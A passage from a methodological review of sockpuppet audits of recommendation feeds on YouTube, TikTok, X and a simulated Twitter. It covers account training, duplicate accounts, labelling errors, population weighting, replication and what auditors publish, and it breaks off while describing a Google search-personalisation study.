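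Escher and colleagues also trained identities, because that result does not describe a child who has been watching Kyrgyz cartoons for a month. Each identity watched ten videos of one kind (Kyrgyz or Russian, for children or for adults) for about five minutes each, then took eight random steps through the site. The researchers analysed 41 to 47 runs of each kind. Identities that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Identities that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

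A child who prefers Kyrgyz would not click at random, so the real decline may be slower. Random clicking can't fully explain the decline, though, because the identities with Kyrgyz adult videos also clicked at random. The study's most striking claim is that children who seek out Kyrgyz videos get fewer of them than new users do. This claim is less certain, because the figures for new users come only from the home page, while the figures for trained identities come from several kinds of page.

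Escher and colleagues also simulated a parent handing a phone to a child. When an identity watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz remained the most common language through all eight steps.

### How to train an account

*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022), an early model for this kind of audit, gives a fuller account of the YouTube experiment by Tomlein and colleagues. The bots watched videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then videos debunking it, so that the researchers could see whether a user can get out of a misinformation bubble. Where a bubble had formed, watching the debunking videos reduced it, by amounts that varied by topic.

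Much of the change came right after the first debunking video, when the number of debunking recommendations jumped both on the home page and next to the video, so YouTube was reacting strongly to what the bot had just watched. An auditor who looks at the recommendations straight after training may mistake the effect of the last video for a lasting profile.

The study's results also depend on how accurately the videos were labelled. The bots met 17,405 different videos. The researchers labelled 2,914 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into those promoting misinformation, those debunking it and neutral ones, which it did with 82% accuracy. If the classifier is right 82% of the time for each class and splits its errors evenly between the other two, it will report that about 13% of videos promote misinformation when the true share is 5%. It is better at measuring change, since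 a true rise of ten percentage points would appear as a rise of about seven.

A trained audit now usually has five steps:

1. **Choose the personas.** A persona is the set of traits and habits that a sockpuppet acts out. It can be as simple as "likes cooking" or include age, education and politics.
2. **Train the accounts.** Some signals work much better than others. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, first had accounts passively watch partisan videos, and found that TikTok did not pick up their politics. Searching for partisan channels by name and then watching their videos worked. They cite earlier research in which following other accounts had the strongest effect, but they avoided follows and likes so as not to inflate real people's numbers.
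3. **Check that the platform has learned the profile.** The auditor needs a criterion that she sets in advance and applies to every account.
4. **Record without adding signals.** TikTok plays videos automatically, so just looking at a feed can change it. Yan and Wu had each account request its feed, copied the video identifiers from TikTok's reply, and closed the connection before anything played.
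5. **Run duplicates of each persona.** Two accounts with the same script soon get different videos, react to them, and drift apart. Suppose the share of political videos varies between duplicates with a standard deviation of 15 points. A comparison of two personas then has a standard error of 10.6 points with four accounts each, and 4.7 points with twenty. Longer recording does not help much if the accounts have settled into different paths.

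The 2026 studies differ greatly in how they carry out these steps. Besides the three already named, they include *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) and the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues.

| Study | Duplicates | Training | Evidence that training was enough | What the personas leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escher and colleagues | 41–47 runs per persona | Ten videos | Earlier research found effects after three videos | Any preference once training ends |
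| Pecher and colleagues | 4 accounts per topic and side | 25 videos from search for each interest, all liked and bookmarked, then a day's wait | Preliminary experiments | Other interests; weaker reactions than a like |
| Yan and Wu | 10 accounts per side | 50 videos a day for three days | A check of every account's feed | Likes, follows and interests besides politics |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5 runs per topic, each with copied accounts | 25 videos from search, then 200 in the feed | Comparison with an untrained account | Likes, follows, comments and second interests |
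| Morosini and colleagues | 20 accounts planned per persona and condition | No separate phase | Results settled after a week | Posting, and memory of earlier posts |

### A suppressed topic or a failed training phase

Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok steers people towards divisive topics or away from them. In September 2025 they ran 64 accounts through American proxies. Each account took one side on flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and used the feed for about an hour a day for 15 days. Half of the accounts also trained on cooking, as a neutral interest. Cooking took over the feeds of these accounts almost completely, whatever the other topic was.

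The other half trained only on the divisive topic, with eight accounts for each. Together, the eight accounts for US politics saw 5,117 videos on their topic, which made up 60% to 80% of their feeds once TikTok had adapted. The flat-earth accounts saw 735, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts only 6. Cooking videos gradually filled the feeds of these three groups. Pecher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that TikTok suppresses videos on topics prone to misinformation and replaces them with safer ones.

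That is plausible, but the training may have failed. The rule that 25 videos are enough came from preliminary experiments, and the study does not describe a separate test that each account had to pass before the measurement began. If an account trained on climate change then gets almost no climate videos, either suppression or failed training could be the cause. An auditor could tell them apart by giving other accounts the same training on a harmless but equally rare subject, such as beekeeping. If those accounts' feeds fill with beekeeping videos, suppression is the better explanation for the missing climate videos.

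The accounts' own behaviour also gave cooking an advantage. Even those without cooking in their training watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video they were shown. Such videos are common in new feeds. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, 8.5% of the videos shown to an untrained account were about cooking, but only 1.5% were about sports betting. An account that engages with both a common subject and a rare one will engage with the common one far more often. Pecher and colleagues reply that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics are about equally popular, yet TikTok treated the two subjects very differently. This weakens the objection, but hashtag counts don't show how often TikTok offers such videos to a new account.

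Labelling errors also matter for the small counts. The study recorded over 80,000 different videos with 68 accounts, or more than a thousand per account. If the language model used for labelling wrongly assigned 1% of them to vaccination, eight accounts would together collect about 90 mislabelled videos, enough to make up most of the 126.

The study found that accounts supporting only one side did not drift toward the other. In January 2026, four more accounts were trained equally on both sides of US politics and kept watching both. They got mostly videos critical of the right, whose share of the political videos grew from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for this imbalance. A p-value that small is possible only if the test treats repeated observations of the same accounts as independent. If each account were equally likely to lean either way, all four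 would lean the same way by chance one time in eight. The researchers suggest that the news at the time may have contributed to the imbalance.

### The same comments in a different order

Yan and Wu checked their training more carefully. They created 25 TikTok accounts, trained ten as left-leaning and ten as right-leaning, and left five untrained. Each day for three days, each trained account searched for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each.

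The researchers then collected about 60 recommended videos per account and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them leaned towards its assigned side than towards the other. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

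Based on these numbers, TikTok had almost certainly learned the profiles of these 17 accounts. Yan and Wu then left out the three accounts that failed, which is reasonable for a study of how TikTok treats people whose politics it has recognised. An estimate for all partisan users would also have to include accounts like those three.

All 22 remaining accounts opened the same 65 election videos from politically neutral channels, chosen because both sides were well represented in the comments. The accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments, with an average Jaccard index above 0.92 on every video, so on average fewer than one comment in twenty differed between two accounts.

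The order varied more. To test whether politics was the reason, Yan and Wu used a statistic called ANOSIM, which extends the idea of a control pair to whole groups. For each video, it ranks all pairs of accounts by how different their comment lists are, and compares pairs from different groups with pairs from the same group:

$$R=\frac{\bar r_B-\bar r_W}{N(N-1)/4}$$

Here $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different groups, $\bar r_W$ the average rank of pairs from the same group, and $N$ the number of accounts. $R$ is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group, and about 0 if the groups make no difference. $R$ was close to 0 for most videos but exceeded 0.25 for more than a quarter of them.

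Yan and Wu identified a cluster of 14 videos with strong differences in order. They report that $R$ was significantly higher in this cluster than elsewhere, but this isn't evidence of a real difference, because they had used $R$ to form the clusters. A better test, which shuffled the accounts' lists between groups, gave p-values below 0.01 for all 14 videos. Among 65 videos, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result per comparison, so the effect on order is probably real.

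The evidence that users see more comments from their own side is much weaker. Only five of the 14 videos had a balanced enough discussion to test this, and all five came from one channel, C-SPAN. For each video, the researchers compared the two groups at each of the top ten positions, separately for left-leaning and right-leaning comments. About five of these 100 tests would be significant by chance. On some videos, right-leaning accounts got more right-leaning comments near the top, but left-leaning comments were more common for left-leaning accounts in some cases and for right-leaning accounts in others. Yan and Wu rightly call this part exploratory.

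### Copying an account to test TikTok's controls

Kaplan and colleagues copied a TikTok account's viewing history to a new account without playing any of the videos on it. They recorded the messages in which the TikTok app reports what a user has watched, altered them to appear to come from the new account, and sent them to TikTok. This came close to letting them go back and try a different action, which feed auditors normally can't do.

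To check that this worked, they made four copies of one account with an interest in cooking and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each, again without reporting any viewing. The share of cooking videos did not differ detectably between the copies and the original, and all of them got far more cooking videos than three untrained accounts did. The method copies only the history of videos watched in the feed, so it leaves out the 25 videos from search.

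Kaplan and colleagues used the copies to test what happens when users no longer want to see a topic. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, but users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video to find it. In a first test on cooking, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed the button. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the pair that kept watching, 16% for the pair that skipped and 4.75% for the pair that pressed the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from an untrained account's.

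The full experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs each. "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. The test for each run treats the videos in a feed as independent, which they are not, so any single result is doubtful. The pattern across runs is more convincing, because if the button were no better than skipping, ten differences would all point the same way only about once in 500 times.

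In the last phase, some accounts started watching the topic again while their copies continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues define a relapse as the accounts that resumed watching getting significantly more of the topic than their copies. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only five after "Not Interested".

These accounts had begun to watch the topic again, so the word may mislead by suggesting that TikTok pushes unwanted videos back at people. A feed that ignored the renewed viewing would also be failing its users. The more useful finding is that the effect of explicitly rejecting a topic seems to last longer than that of skipping its videos. The experiment doesn't show how well the button works for most people, because its accounts rejected one topic with perfect consistency and never took up another, whereas real users are less persistent and often find something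 else to watch.

Labelling errors also affect the levels measured here. The language model that identified cooking videos found only 79% of those that human raters recognised, so the feed where it detected 44.5% cooking videos probably contained about 55%.

### Changing one attribute at a time on X

A left-leaning woman of 25 and a right-leaning man of 60 get different feeds on X, but simply comparing the feeds can't show whether X is reacting to their age, their sex or what they do on the site. To separate these causes, Morosini and colleagues kept an account's behaviour fixed and changed only what X could see of its owner. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, place, race, education and political type, and planned 80 accounts for each. One group of 20 showed X the persona's own attributes. Three other groups of 20 each changed one attribute: the birth date, the gender suggested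 by the name, or the location of the IP address.

The language model GPT-4o controlled the accounts. For each post, it used a description of the persona to decide whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. The description stayed the same when an account's visible attribute changed. An account with a woman's name in a male persona's group still behaved like the male persona, so the experiment measured how X responds to the name, not what women on X see.

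The audit ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. According to the abstract, 1,120 agents were deployed, but 294 accounts failed X's verification and only 826 ran, or about 15 for each combination of persona and condition. They recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. Their sessions were split evenly between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

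The share of toxic posts was 39% higher in the "For You" feed than in "Following", the share of polarising posts was 32% higher and the share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher. The share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. For left-leaning personas, the share of toxic posts was 80% higher in "For You", but for right-leaning personas it did not change detectably. The share of right-leaning posts rose by similar amounts for both groups. The researchers calculated the margins of error by resampling whole personas, which is the right unit. Because there were only 14 personas, the margins are wide, ranging from 14% to 70% for the 39% increase in toxic posts.

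Changing age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. Two of 18 average effects were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and neither was afterwards. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. Joint tests also indicated that the effects varied between personas. X may therefore respond to users' visible attributes in ways that cancel out in the average, but about 15 accounts per group is too few to identify reliably which users are affected.

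As evidence that the accounts had run long enough, Morosini and colleagues show that the estimates changed during the first week but hardly at all afterwards. For example, "For You" had 22% fewer left-leaning posts than "Following" on the first day, but only 6% fewer over the first week. The later stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because each estimate includes all earlier days, so new data change it less and less. Half of the accounts were also active for 12 days or less, so they added nothing after the second week. A better test would be to estimate each week separately, using only accounts that lasted throughout.

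### Whether language models make better sockpuppets

Older sockpuppets followed rules such as "watch every video with this hashtag". Many videos have no useful hashtag, and creators use code words to get around moderation. Language models can instead classify a video from its description or transcript. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the topic of 95% to 98% of videos and the side they took for 90% to 100%. This improves on hashtag rules, but it adds a risk when the model that chooses the videos also labels the results, as in both TikTok feed studies. If the model misclassifies some kind of video as cooking, the account will watch those videos, TikTok will recommend more of them, and the study will count them as cooking. Morosini and colleagues avoided this by using other models to label the posts.

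A more ambitious approach is to have a model simulate a whole person. The model can react to posts that no predefined rule covers, and the auditor knows its political views because she specified them before it saw any content. With real users, she often has to infer political views from behaviour that the feed has already influenced.

But the agents on X did not behave much like people. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions. Their instructions were to react to at least one post in five, and they reacted to 63%. They judged each post with no memory of the previous one, so they could not get bored or curious. They also spent time on every post, even those they ignored, because GPT-4o took time to choose an action. A platform that treats time spent on a post as a sign of interest would have recorded interest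 in every post.

Morosini and colleagues accept that such habits may distort the overall levels of toxic or political posts. They argue that the comparisons of age, gender and location are safer, because all accounts of a persona share the same habits and any additive bias cancels out. That argument holds only if X responds to a name or birth date in the same way however the user behaves. The effects in the study varied from persona to persona, which suggests that it does not. X may therefore respond to age differently for an agent that opens replies all day than for a person of the same age and politics.

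One remedy is to base the agents' behaviour on that of real people. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PersonaAct* that existing simulators are unrealistic because they rely on text and are only weakly personalised. They train agents for short-video platforms on records of what real users did, with images as well as text. Other auditors have bots replay real users' histories. With either method, an auditor could test the agents by showing them and a group of recruited users the same posts, and comparing how often each group skips posts, likes them and opens the replies. Without such a test, it is safer to describe the results only as what the platform shows these agents.

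### From personas to a population average

Trained accounts can show what users with a history see, which is the missing part of a population average. Fresh identities also belong in the average, as a group with a very small weight. In the following invented example, the auditor measures the share of political videos in a feed.

| Group | Share of users | Videos per day | Political videos |
|---|---|---|---|
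| Left-leaning | 25% | 100 | 45% |
| Right-leaning | 20% | 100 | 40% |
| Not interested in politics | 55% | 60 | 8% |

A simple average of the three personas gives a political share of 31%. Weighting them by their share of users gives 24%, the political share of the average user's feed, which an auditor needs if she is studying users' experience. Weighting them by the number of videos they watch gives 28%, the political share of all videos watched on the platform, which she needs if she is studying how much political content the platform distributes. For a ratio, such as the increase in toxic posts between two feeds on X, she should average the amounts in each feed first and then divide.

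Leaving out a group can weaken an audit's estimate more than weighting it badly. Without a persona for the uninterested users, the auditor would know only that the average user's feed is between 19% and 74% political. The X audit has such a gap. It uses the Pew Research Center's nine political types, but none of its 14 personas is a "Stressed Sideliner", a type that is disengaged from politics and makes up 15% of American adults. Four are "Outsider Left", a type that makes up 10% of the public, though this group is young and probably makes up a larger share of X users.

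This happened because Morosini and colleagues drew the personas at random from population statistics. That would produce the right proportions with thousands of personas, but with 14 there is about a 10% chance of missing a group of that size altogether. It would be better to create at least one persona for every group and then weight the results to match the population. Several personas per group would be better still, because 80 copies of one persona give a precise picture of what just one imagined person sees.

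The weights need the following data:

- **The platform's users.** National population figures are not enough. Morosini and colleagues multiplied each age group's share of the population by a rate of Twitter use, which is the right method. But their rates run from 84% of people under 30 to 45% of those over 65, which look more like figures for social media as a whole. If so, older people have too much weight.
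- **Combinations of traits.** Separate figures for age and politics do not show how many young conservatives use the platform. A survey has to ask the same people about both, and about the platform.
- **Time spent.** Without it, the auditor can describe the average user but not the average view.
- **Habits and interests.** A census does not record who skips political videos or likes every recipe. For personas such as "supports vaccination and likes cooking", the auditor needs viewing records from real users or from the platform.
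- **Age of the accounts.** Every account in these audits was new or nearly new. If a platform treats a month-old account differently from one with five years of history, weighting by age and politics will not correct for it.

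## Simulations, method comparisons and repeated audits

Every audit of a feed involves choices that have little to do with the auditor's question, such as how many accounts a sockpuppet follows or how long it watches each video. Researchers have tested how much these choices matter by simulating a platform, by running two versions of an audit side by side, and by repeating old audits years later.

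### A simulated Twitter

An auditor of a real platform can't check her estimate against the right answer, because only the platform knows what all its users see. For *Auditing the audits* (2024), researchers built a simulation of Twitter in which they could compute every user's feed.

The researchers started with 739 volunteers, whose browsers recorded 16.7 million views of tweets, about 91,000 likes and about 21,000 retweets. They used these records to train models that predict how likely a user is to like or retweet a given tweet. They then picked 6,363 real accounts from a database of French political Twitter and collected two weeks of tweets from about two-thirds of the accounts each one followed.

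Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days and got two feeds, both made from the previous 18 hours of tweets. One showed the newest tweets first. The other ranked tweets by the predicted chance of a like plus the predicted chance of a retweet. The number of tweets that simulated users read per session matched the volunteers' real sessions, in which the median was 30 tweets.

The researchers could then ask how much older the tweets in a ranked feed are than those in a chronological one, a question from earlier audits of Twitter.

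| Simulated audit | Median age, chronological feed | Median age, ranked feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic settings | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Users who follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An audit whose sockpuppets follow few accounts would miss nearly half of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. If a user follows a thousand accounts, tweets from the last few minutes can fill her chronological feed, while the ranked feed still draws on 18 hours of tweets. One sentence in the study states that following few accounts leads an audit to overestimate the difference, but the study's own figures show the opposite. Short sessions exaggerate the difference, but by much less than following few accounts understates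 it. They also make the ranked feed look less varied. With ten tweets per session, author diversity was 40% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, compared with 30% lower in realistic sessions.

Real audits have used unrealistic settings. In an audit of Twitter by Bartley and colleagues (2021), each sockpuppet followed 55 to 59 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 and a third follow more than a thousand.

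The choice of measure can reverse a result. With the ranked feed, 9.7% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from a member of parliament for the far-left party LFI, but far-left users saw such tweets 34.4% more times in total. An auditor who reported only one of these measures would miss that ranking showed the tweets more often but to fewer people.

Averages over all users also hid differences between groups. Over the whole simulated population, ranking favoured right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones, as in Twitter's own experiment. Within each political group, it mostly favoured politicians close to the users' own views. The researchers conclude that ranking "merely" favours like-minded content, which slightly overstates the result, because the population average is still correct for that population and the breakdown helps to explain it. But these users were politically active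 French accounts, so the average is weak evidence about Twitter users in general.

The simulation shows how an audit's settings can distort its results under a known ranking rule, but the errors may be larger or smaller on the live platform. The simulated feeds contained only tweets that followed accounts had posted or retweeted. X now also recommends posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which probably makes the number of followed accounts less important. The comparison by number of friends is between different users, who may also differ in other ways. A simulated user's reactions never changed the next day's feed, so auditors can't use the study to decide how long to train a sockpuppet or to determine whether a feed becomes more extreme over time.

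### Two versions of a YouTube audit side by side

*How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2023) tested audit choices on YouTube itself. Each sockpuppet watched 32 training videos, either obscure ones that promoted fringe views or popular ones that gave the mainstream view of the same topics. It then watched one "seed" video on another subject and followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps. Five identical sockpuppets took different paths from the same seed, and their recommendations were combined into one tree.

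For each choice, the researchers collected at least four trees per setting and kept the sockpuppets within seconds of one another. They compared the recommended videos' view counts, channels and topics, and subtracted a noise floor taken from trees with the same setting.

| Choice | Effect on recommendations | What it means for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos | Changed popularity, and sometimes topics slightly | No saving; report the full list |
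| Last video before measurement | Changed popularity more than the training videos did | No saving; report which video it was |
| Number of steps | Average views fell from 13.7 million at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth | No saving; report the depth |
| Clearing the watch history | Changed popularity and topics | Clear and reuse accounts |
| Logged in, or logged out with cookies kept | No difference found | Use browsers in place of accounts |
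| Watching 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each video | No difference found | Watch only part of each video |
| Clicking a link or loading its address | No difference found | Load the address |

YouTube often asks for a verified phone number for each account, but a browser with cookies needs none. If training videos average half an hour, watching a tenth of each cuts the training time from 16 hours to about an hour and a half. Chandio and colleagues suspect that YouTube counts a video as watched after 30 seconds. For most of their videos, 10% was longer than that, so 10% may not be enough for shorter videos.

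The evidence that these shortcuts are harmless is weak, because most comparisons had only four trees on each side. For logged-in against logged-out browsers, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.9 to +1.0 million views. The average recommended video had 8 or 9 million views, so an effect of 10% could have gone unnoticed. For watching 50% against 25%, the interval ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers seem to have resampled pairs of trees as if they were independent, although each tree belongs to several pairs.

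The logged-out browsers also kept their cookies throughout, so the result supports replacing an account with a browser with a history. It does not show that an anonymous identity gets the same recommendations as a logged-in user.

Accounts with cleared histories got different recommendations from accounts that kept theirs. Chandio and colleagues did not compare cleared accounts with new ones, and they rightly do not claim that the two are equivalent. An auditor who wants to reuse accounts can easily run that comparison in a pilot.

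The finding about the last video matters most for interpreting other audits. Switching this seed video changed the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million, while switching all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Two audits with the same training could therefore disagree because their sockpuppets ended on different videos. Chandio and colleagues suggest that such choices help explain why some studies find that YouTube leads users to extreme videos and others to mainstream ones.

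### Repeating an audit of YouTube

Side-by-side tests hold the date constant, so checking whether a result lasts means repeating the audit later. The YouTube experiment of March 2021, in which bots watched conspiracy videos and then debunking ones, was partly such a repeat. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) compared the experiment's first half with an audit that Hussein, Juneja and Mitra had carried out in mid-2019.

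The earlier team had published its videos, queries and labels, so Tomlein and colleagues could reuse the same five topics, a subset of the queries and all the training videos that were still available. They scored each list of videos from −1 (all debunking) to 1 (all promoting misinformation). YouTube had promised improvements in the meantime, but the average score rose from −0.46 to −0.42 for search results and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations. Neither change was statistically significant.

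Recommendations changed in opposite directions on different topics, which the averages did not show. After bots had watched anti-vaccine videos, the share of debunking videos among the recommendations fell from 29% to 9%, and the share of promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%. For moon-landing conspiracies, the share of debunking videos rose from 23% to 40%.

Tomlein and colleagues traced some of the changes to new content. The pandemic had changed what people posted about vaccines, one conspiracy channel was posting more about the flat earth, and the singer Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. A change in results therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm changed. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the 2019 audit ran each scenario only once. In the pilot for the replication, repeated runs with identical settings shared only about 70% of their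 recommended videos.

### Repeating audits of TikTok

A replication on TikTok, which tested findings from two studies, went less smoothly. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts in the summer of 2021. In each pair, one account performed an action such as liking or following, and the other only scrolled. They concluded that following a creator influenced the feed most. Their abstract ranks liking second and watching third, but their results section reverses this order.

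In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed viewing records from 347 volunteers and used five bots for comparison. They estimated that TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos, mainly in response to likes and follows.

Researchers at KInIT, which also carried out the YouTube replication, reran much of this work in January and February 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They used 17 scenarios, each with an active account and a control. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The project took roughly nine person-months.

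| Question | Original studies | Replication | Did the finding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does location change the feed? | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Yes |
| What share of videos matches the user's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% | Perhaps, but the measures differ |
| Does longer watching have more effect? | Yes, according to Boeker and Urman | Clearly at 400% of a video's length, barely at 200% | Partly |
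| Which action matters most? | Following, or liking and following | Watching | No |

The agreement on the share of matching videos is weaker than it looks because the two studies counted matches differently. Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video she had liked. The replication counted videos with hashtags from a fixed list of popular subjects, including "food", "fun" and "cat". Many such videos would appear in anyone's feed. The replication also matched parts of hashtags, so "cat" could match "education".

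The change in which action mattered most may have a technical cause. After the experiment, the KInIT team used the right of access under European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on the accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Accounts of ordinary people who used only TikTok's website had the same gap, while likes and follows from the mobile app appeared as expected. If the recommender never received these actions, they could not have influenced the feed. Boeker and Urman also used the website but did find an effect of following, which suggests that the site passed follows to the recommender in 2021.

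The ranking is also doubtful because it rests on changes of one or two percentage points in hashtag similarity, from one or two pairs of accounts per scenario. The team also reports that liking reduced the share of matching videos until about the thousandth video and then increased it sharply. But each account watched only about a thousand videos, according to the paper, so it is unclear where the later data come from.

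The replication also does not show that feeds became more diverse, because the two similarity figures it compares measure different things. The 35% for 2021 is the share of posts that two identical accounts had in common. The 10% for 2025 is the average overlap in hashtags between a video from one identical account's feed and a video from the other's. By the 2025 measure, even videos within a single account's feed had a similarity of only about 20%, so two identical feeds would also score far below 100%.

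The team warns that the choice of similarity measure can determine the result. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, a difference in location cut similarity to about a tenth of that between control accounts in the same country. When one matching hashtag was enough to count two videos as similar, similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

### Platform, content or missing detail

Missing details caused much of the KInIT team's work. Boeker and Urman published their code but didn't describe the database it needed, so the team had to reconstruct the database. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers also left out settings such as how long accounts watched videos in some scenarios. In one of the original designs, accounts spent less time on videos that matched their interests than on other videos, and the team corrected this.

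The replication also had to adapt to changes in content and in TikTok itself. One of Boeker and Urman's accounts had an interest in "euro2020", a football tournament that was long over by 2025. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and TikTok altered the structure of its pages several times during the replication.

All this meant that the team couldn't repeat the old audits exactly. Repetition with changes is common in the field. Said (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, found that reproductions of recommender research often extend the earlier experiments and don't strictly repeat them. Extensions can be more useful than exact copies, but they make a different answer hard to explain. If $Y$ is the measured effect, the change between an old audit in 2021 and a new one in 2025 has two parts:

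$$Y_{\text{new},2025}-Y_{\text{old},2021}=(Y_{\text{new},2025}-Y_{\text{old},2025})+(Y_{\text{old},2025}-Y_{\text{old},2021})$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the method, and the second is the effect of changes in the platform and its content. Suppose the old audit found an effect of 10 points and the new one finds 2. If a small rerun of the old method in 2025 gives 9, the change of method accounts for 7 points of the 8-point drop. Without that rerun, the auditor can't tell how much of the drop came from the method and how much from the platform and its content. The TikTok replication has no such rerun for most of its comparisons, so its evidence that the recommender itself changed is weak.

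To distinguish changes in the algorithm from changes in the content, an auditor also needs the list of items from the first audit. She can then exclude anything uploaded since and check whether the remaining items still rank in the same order. Neither of the original TikTok studies had released the videos its bots received, so this check was not possible.

### Repeatable now, out of date later

The KInIT team ran four of its scenarios twice within weeks, with new accounts each time, and found no significant differences between the runs. Such a repeat tests whether the result was due to chance differences between accounts or days, but not whether it will hold next year.

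Boeker and Urman warned that their findings might be accurate only for a short time. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a later audit of TikTok advertising, still lists low reproducibility and short-term validity among the weaknesses of current audits. Pecher and colleagues say that their 2026 results are tied to the period of the study, and that measuring long-term drift would take months of data. Their accounts also liked and bookmarked videos through the website, so TikTok may have ignored some of those signals. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this risk by using the app.

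Two audits several years apart show that something changed, but not when or how often. The KInIT team therefore recommends repeated audits over long periods. An auditor with a budget for 120 accounts could run ten a month for a year instead of all 120 at once. If results vary between accounts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 1.4 points for the single large audit and 4.7 for each monthly one. A change between two particular months would have to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant. She could detect a smaller change if it lasted, by comparing the average of several months before it with the average of several months after.

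### What to publish

An auditor who wants others to be able to repeat her work should release the following:

- The code, in a permanent archive, with the structure of the database and the versions of all software. Someone who did not write it should first try to run it.
- Every setting, even those that seem unimportant. Chandio and colleagues' results show why this includes the training videos, the last video before measurement and the number of steps. The simulation of Twitter adds the number of followed accounts and the length of sessions. The TikTok replication adds whether the sockpuppets used the website or the app.
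- Every item that each account received, including the controls, with its position and the time. She should save the descriptions immediately. Vombatkere and colleagues could not get them for about 16% of their volunteers' videos, because the videos had been deleted or made private. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers searched for posts months after their sockpuppets had seen them, and warn that deletions in the meantime lowered the share they could retrieve.
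- The instructions for labelling, a sample of human labels, and the exact model and prompt if a language model did the labelling.
- Failed runs, banned accounts, and the data before any correction. Boeker and Urman saw sudden drops in the difference between feeds around weekends, assumed that software updates had caused them, and smoothed them out. People may also simply post and watch different things at weekends, and only the uncorrected data would let others check.
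- Results for each account, and at least one alternative measure alongside the one she chose in advance.
- Evidence that the platform registered what the sockpuppets did, such as the reply to a data request.
- A small version of the experiment that another team could run in a few days, with its expected results and noise floor. Later auditors could run it alongside their own design to find out whether a new answer comes from the platform or from the method.

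## Comparisons with the results real users receive

Repeating an audit shows whether its sockpuppets get the same results again, but researchers have to record what real users see to find out whether people get those results too. The comparisons with Hannák's crowdworkers and Bobble's users found differences well above the noise, but did not establish how much of the difference came from the users' own histories.

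### A private window in the participant's own browser

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) compared each participant's Google results with those from a clean browser session. They recruited 187 people in the United States through two online platforms between 19 January and 17 February 2017, around Donald Trump's inauguration. Participants answered a survey and installed a Chrome extension that ran the same searches simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window. The normal window had the participant's cookies and, if they were signed in, their Google login, while the incognito window had neither. Both windows used the same computer and IP address, so the comparison isolates the effect of cookies and logins.

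The searches started from 21 political terms, such as "Donald Trump" and "Russia". For each term, the extension added the four queries that Google's autocomplete suggested, giving up to 105 queries per person and 15,337 pairs of pages in total. The researchers measured personalisation as one minus rank-biased overlap. They set $p$ to 0.938 so that the first 13 ranks would carry 80.4% of the weight, which matched their share of clicks in click data.

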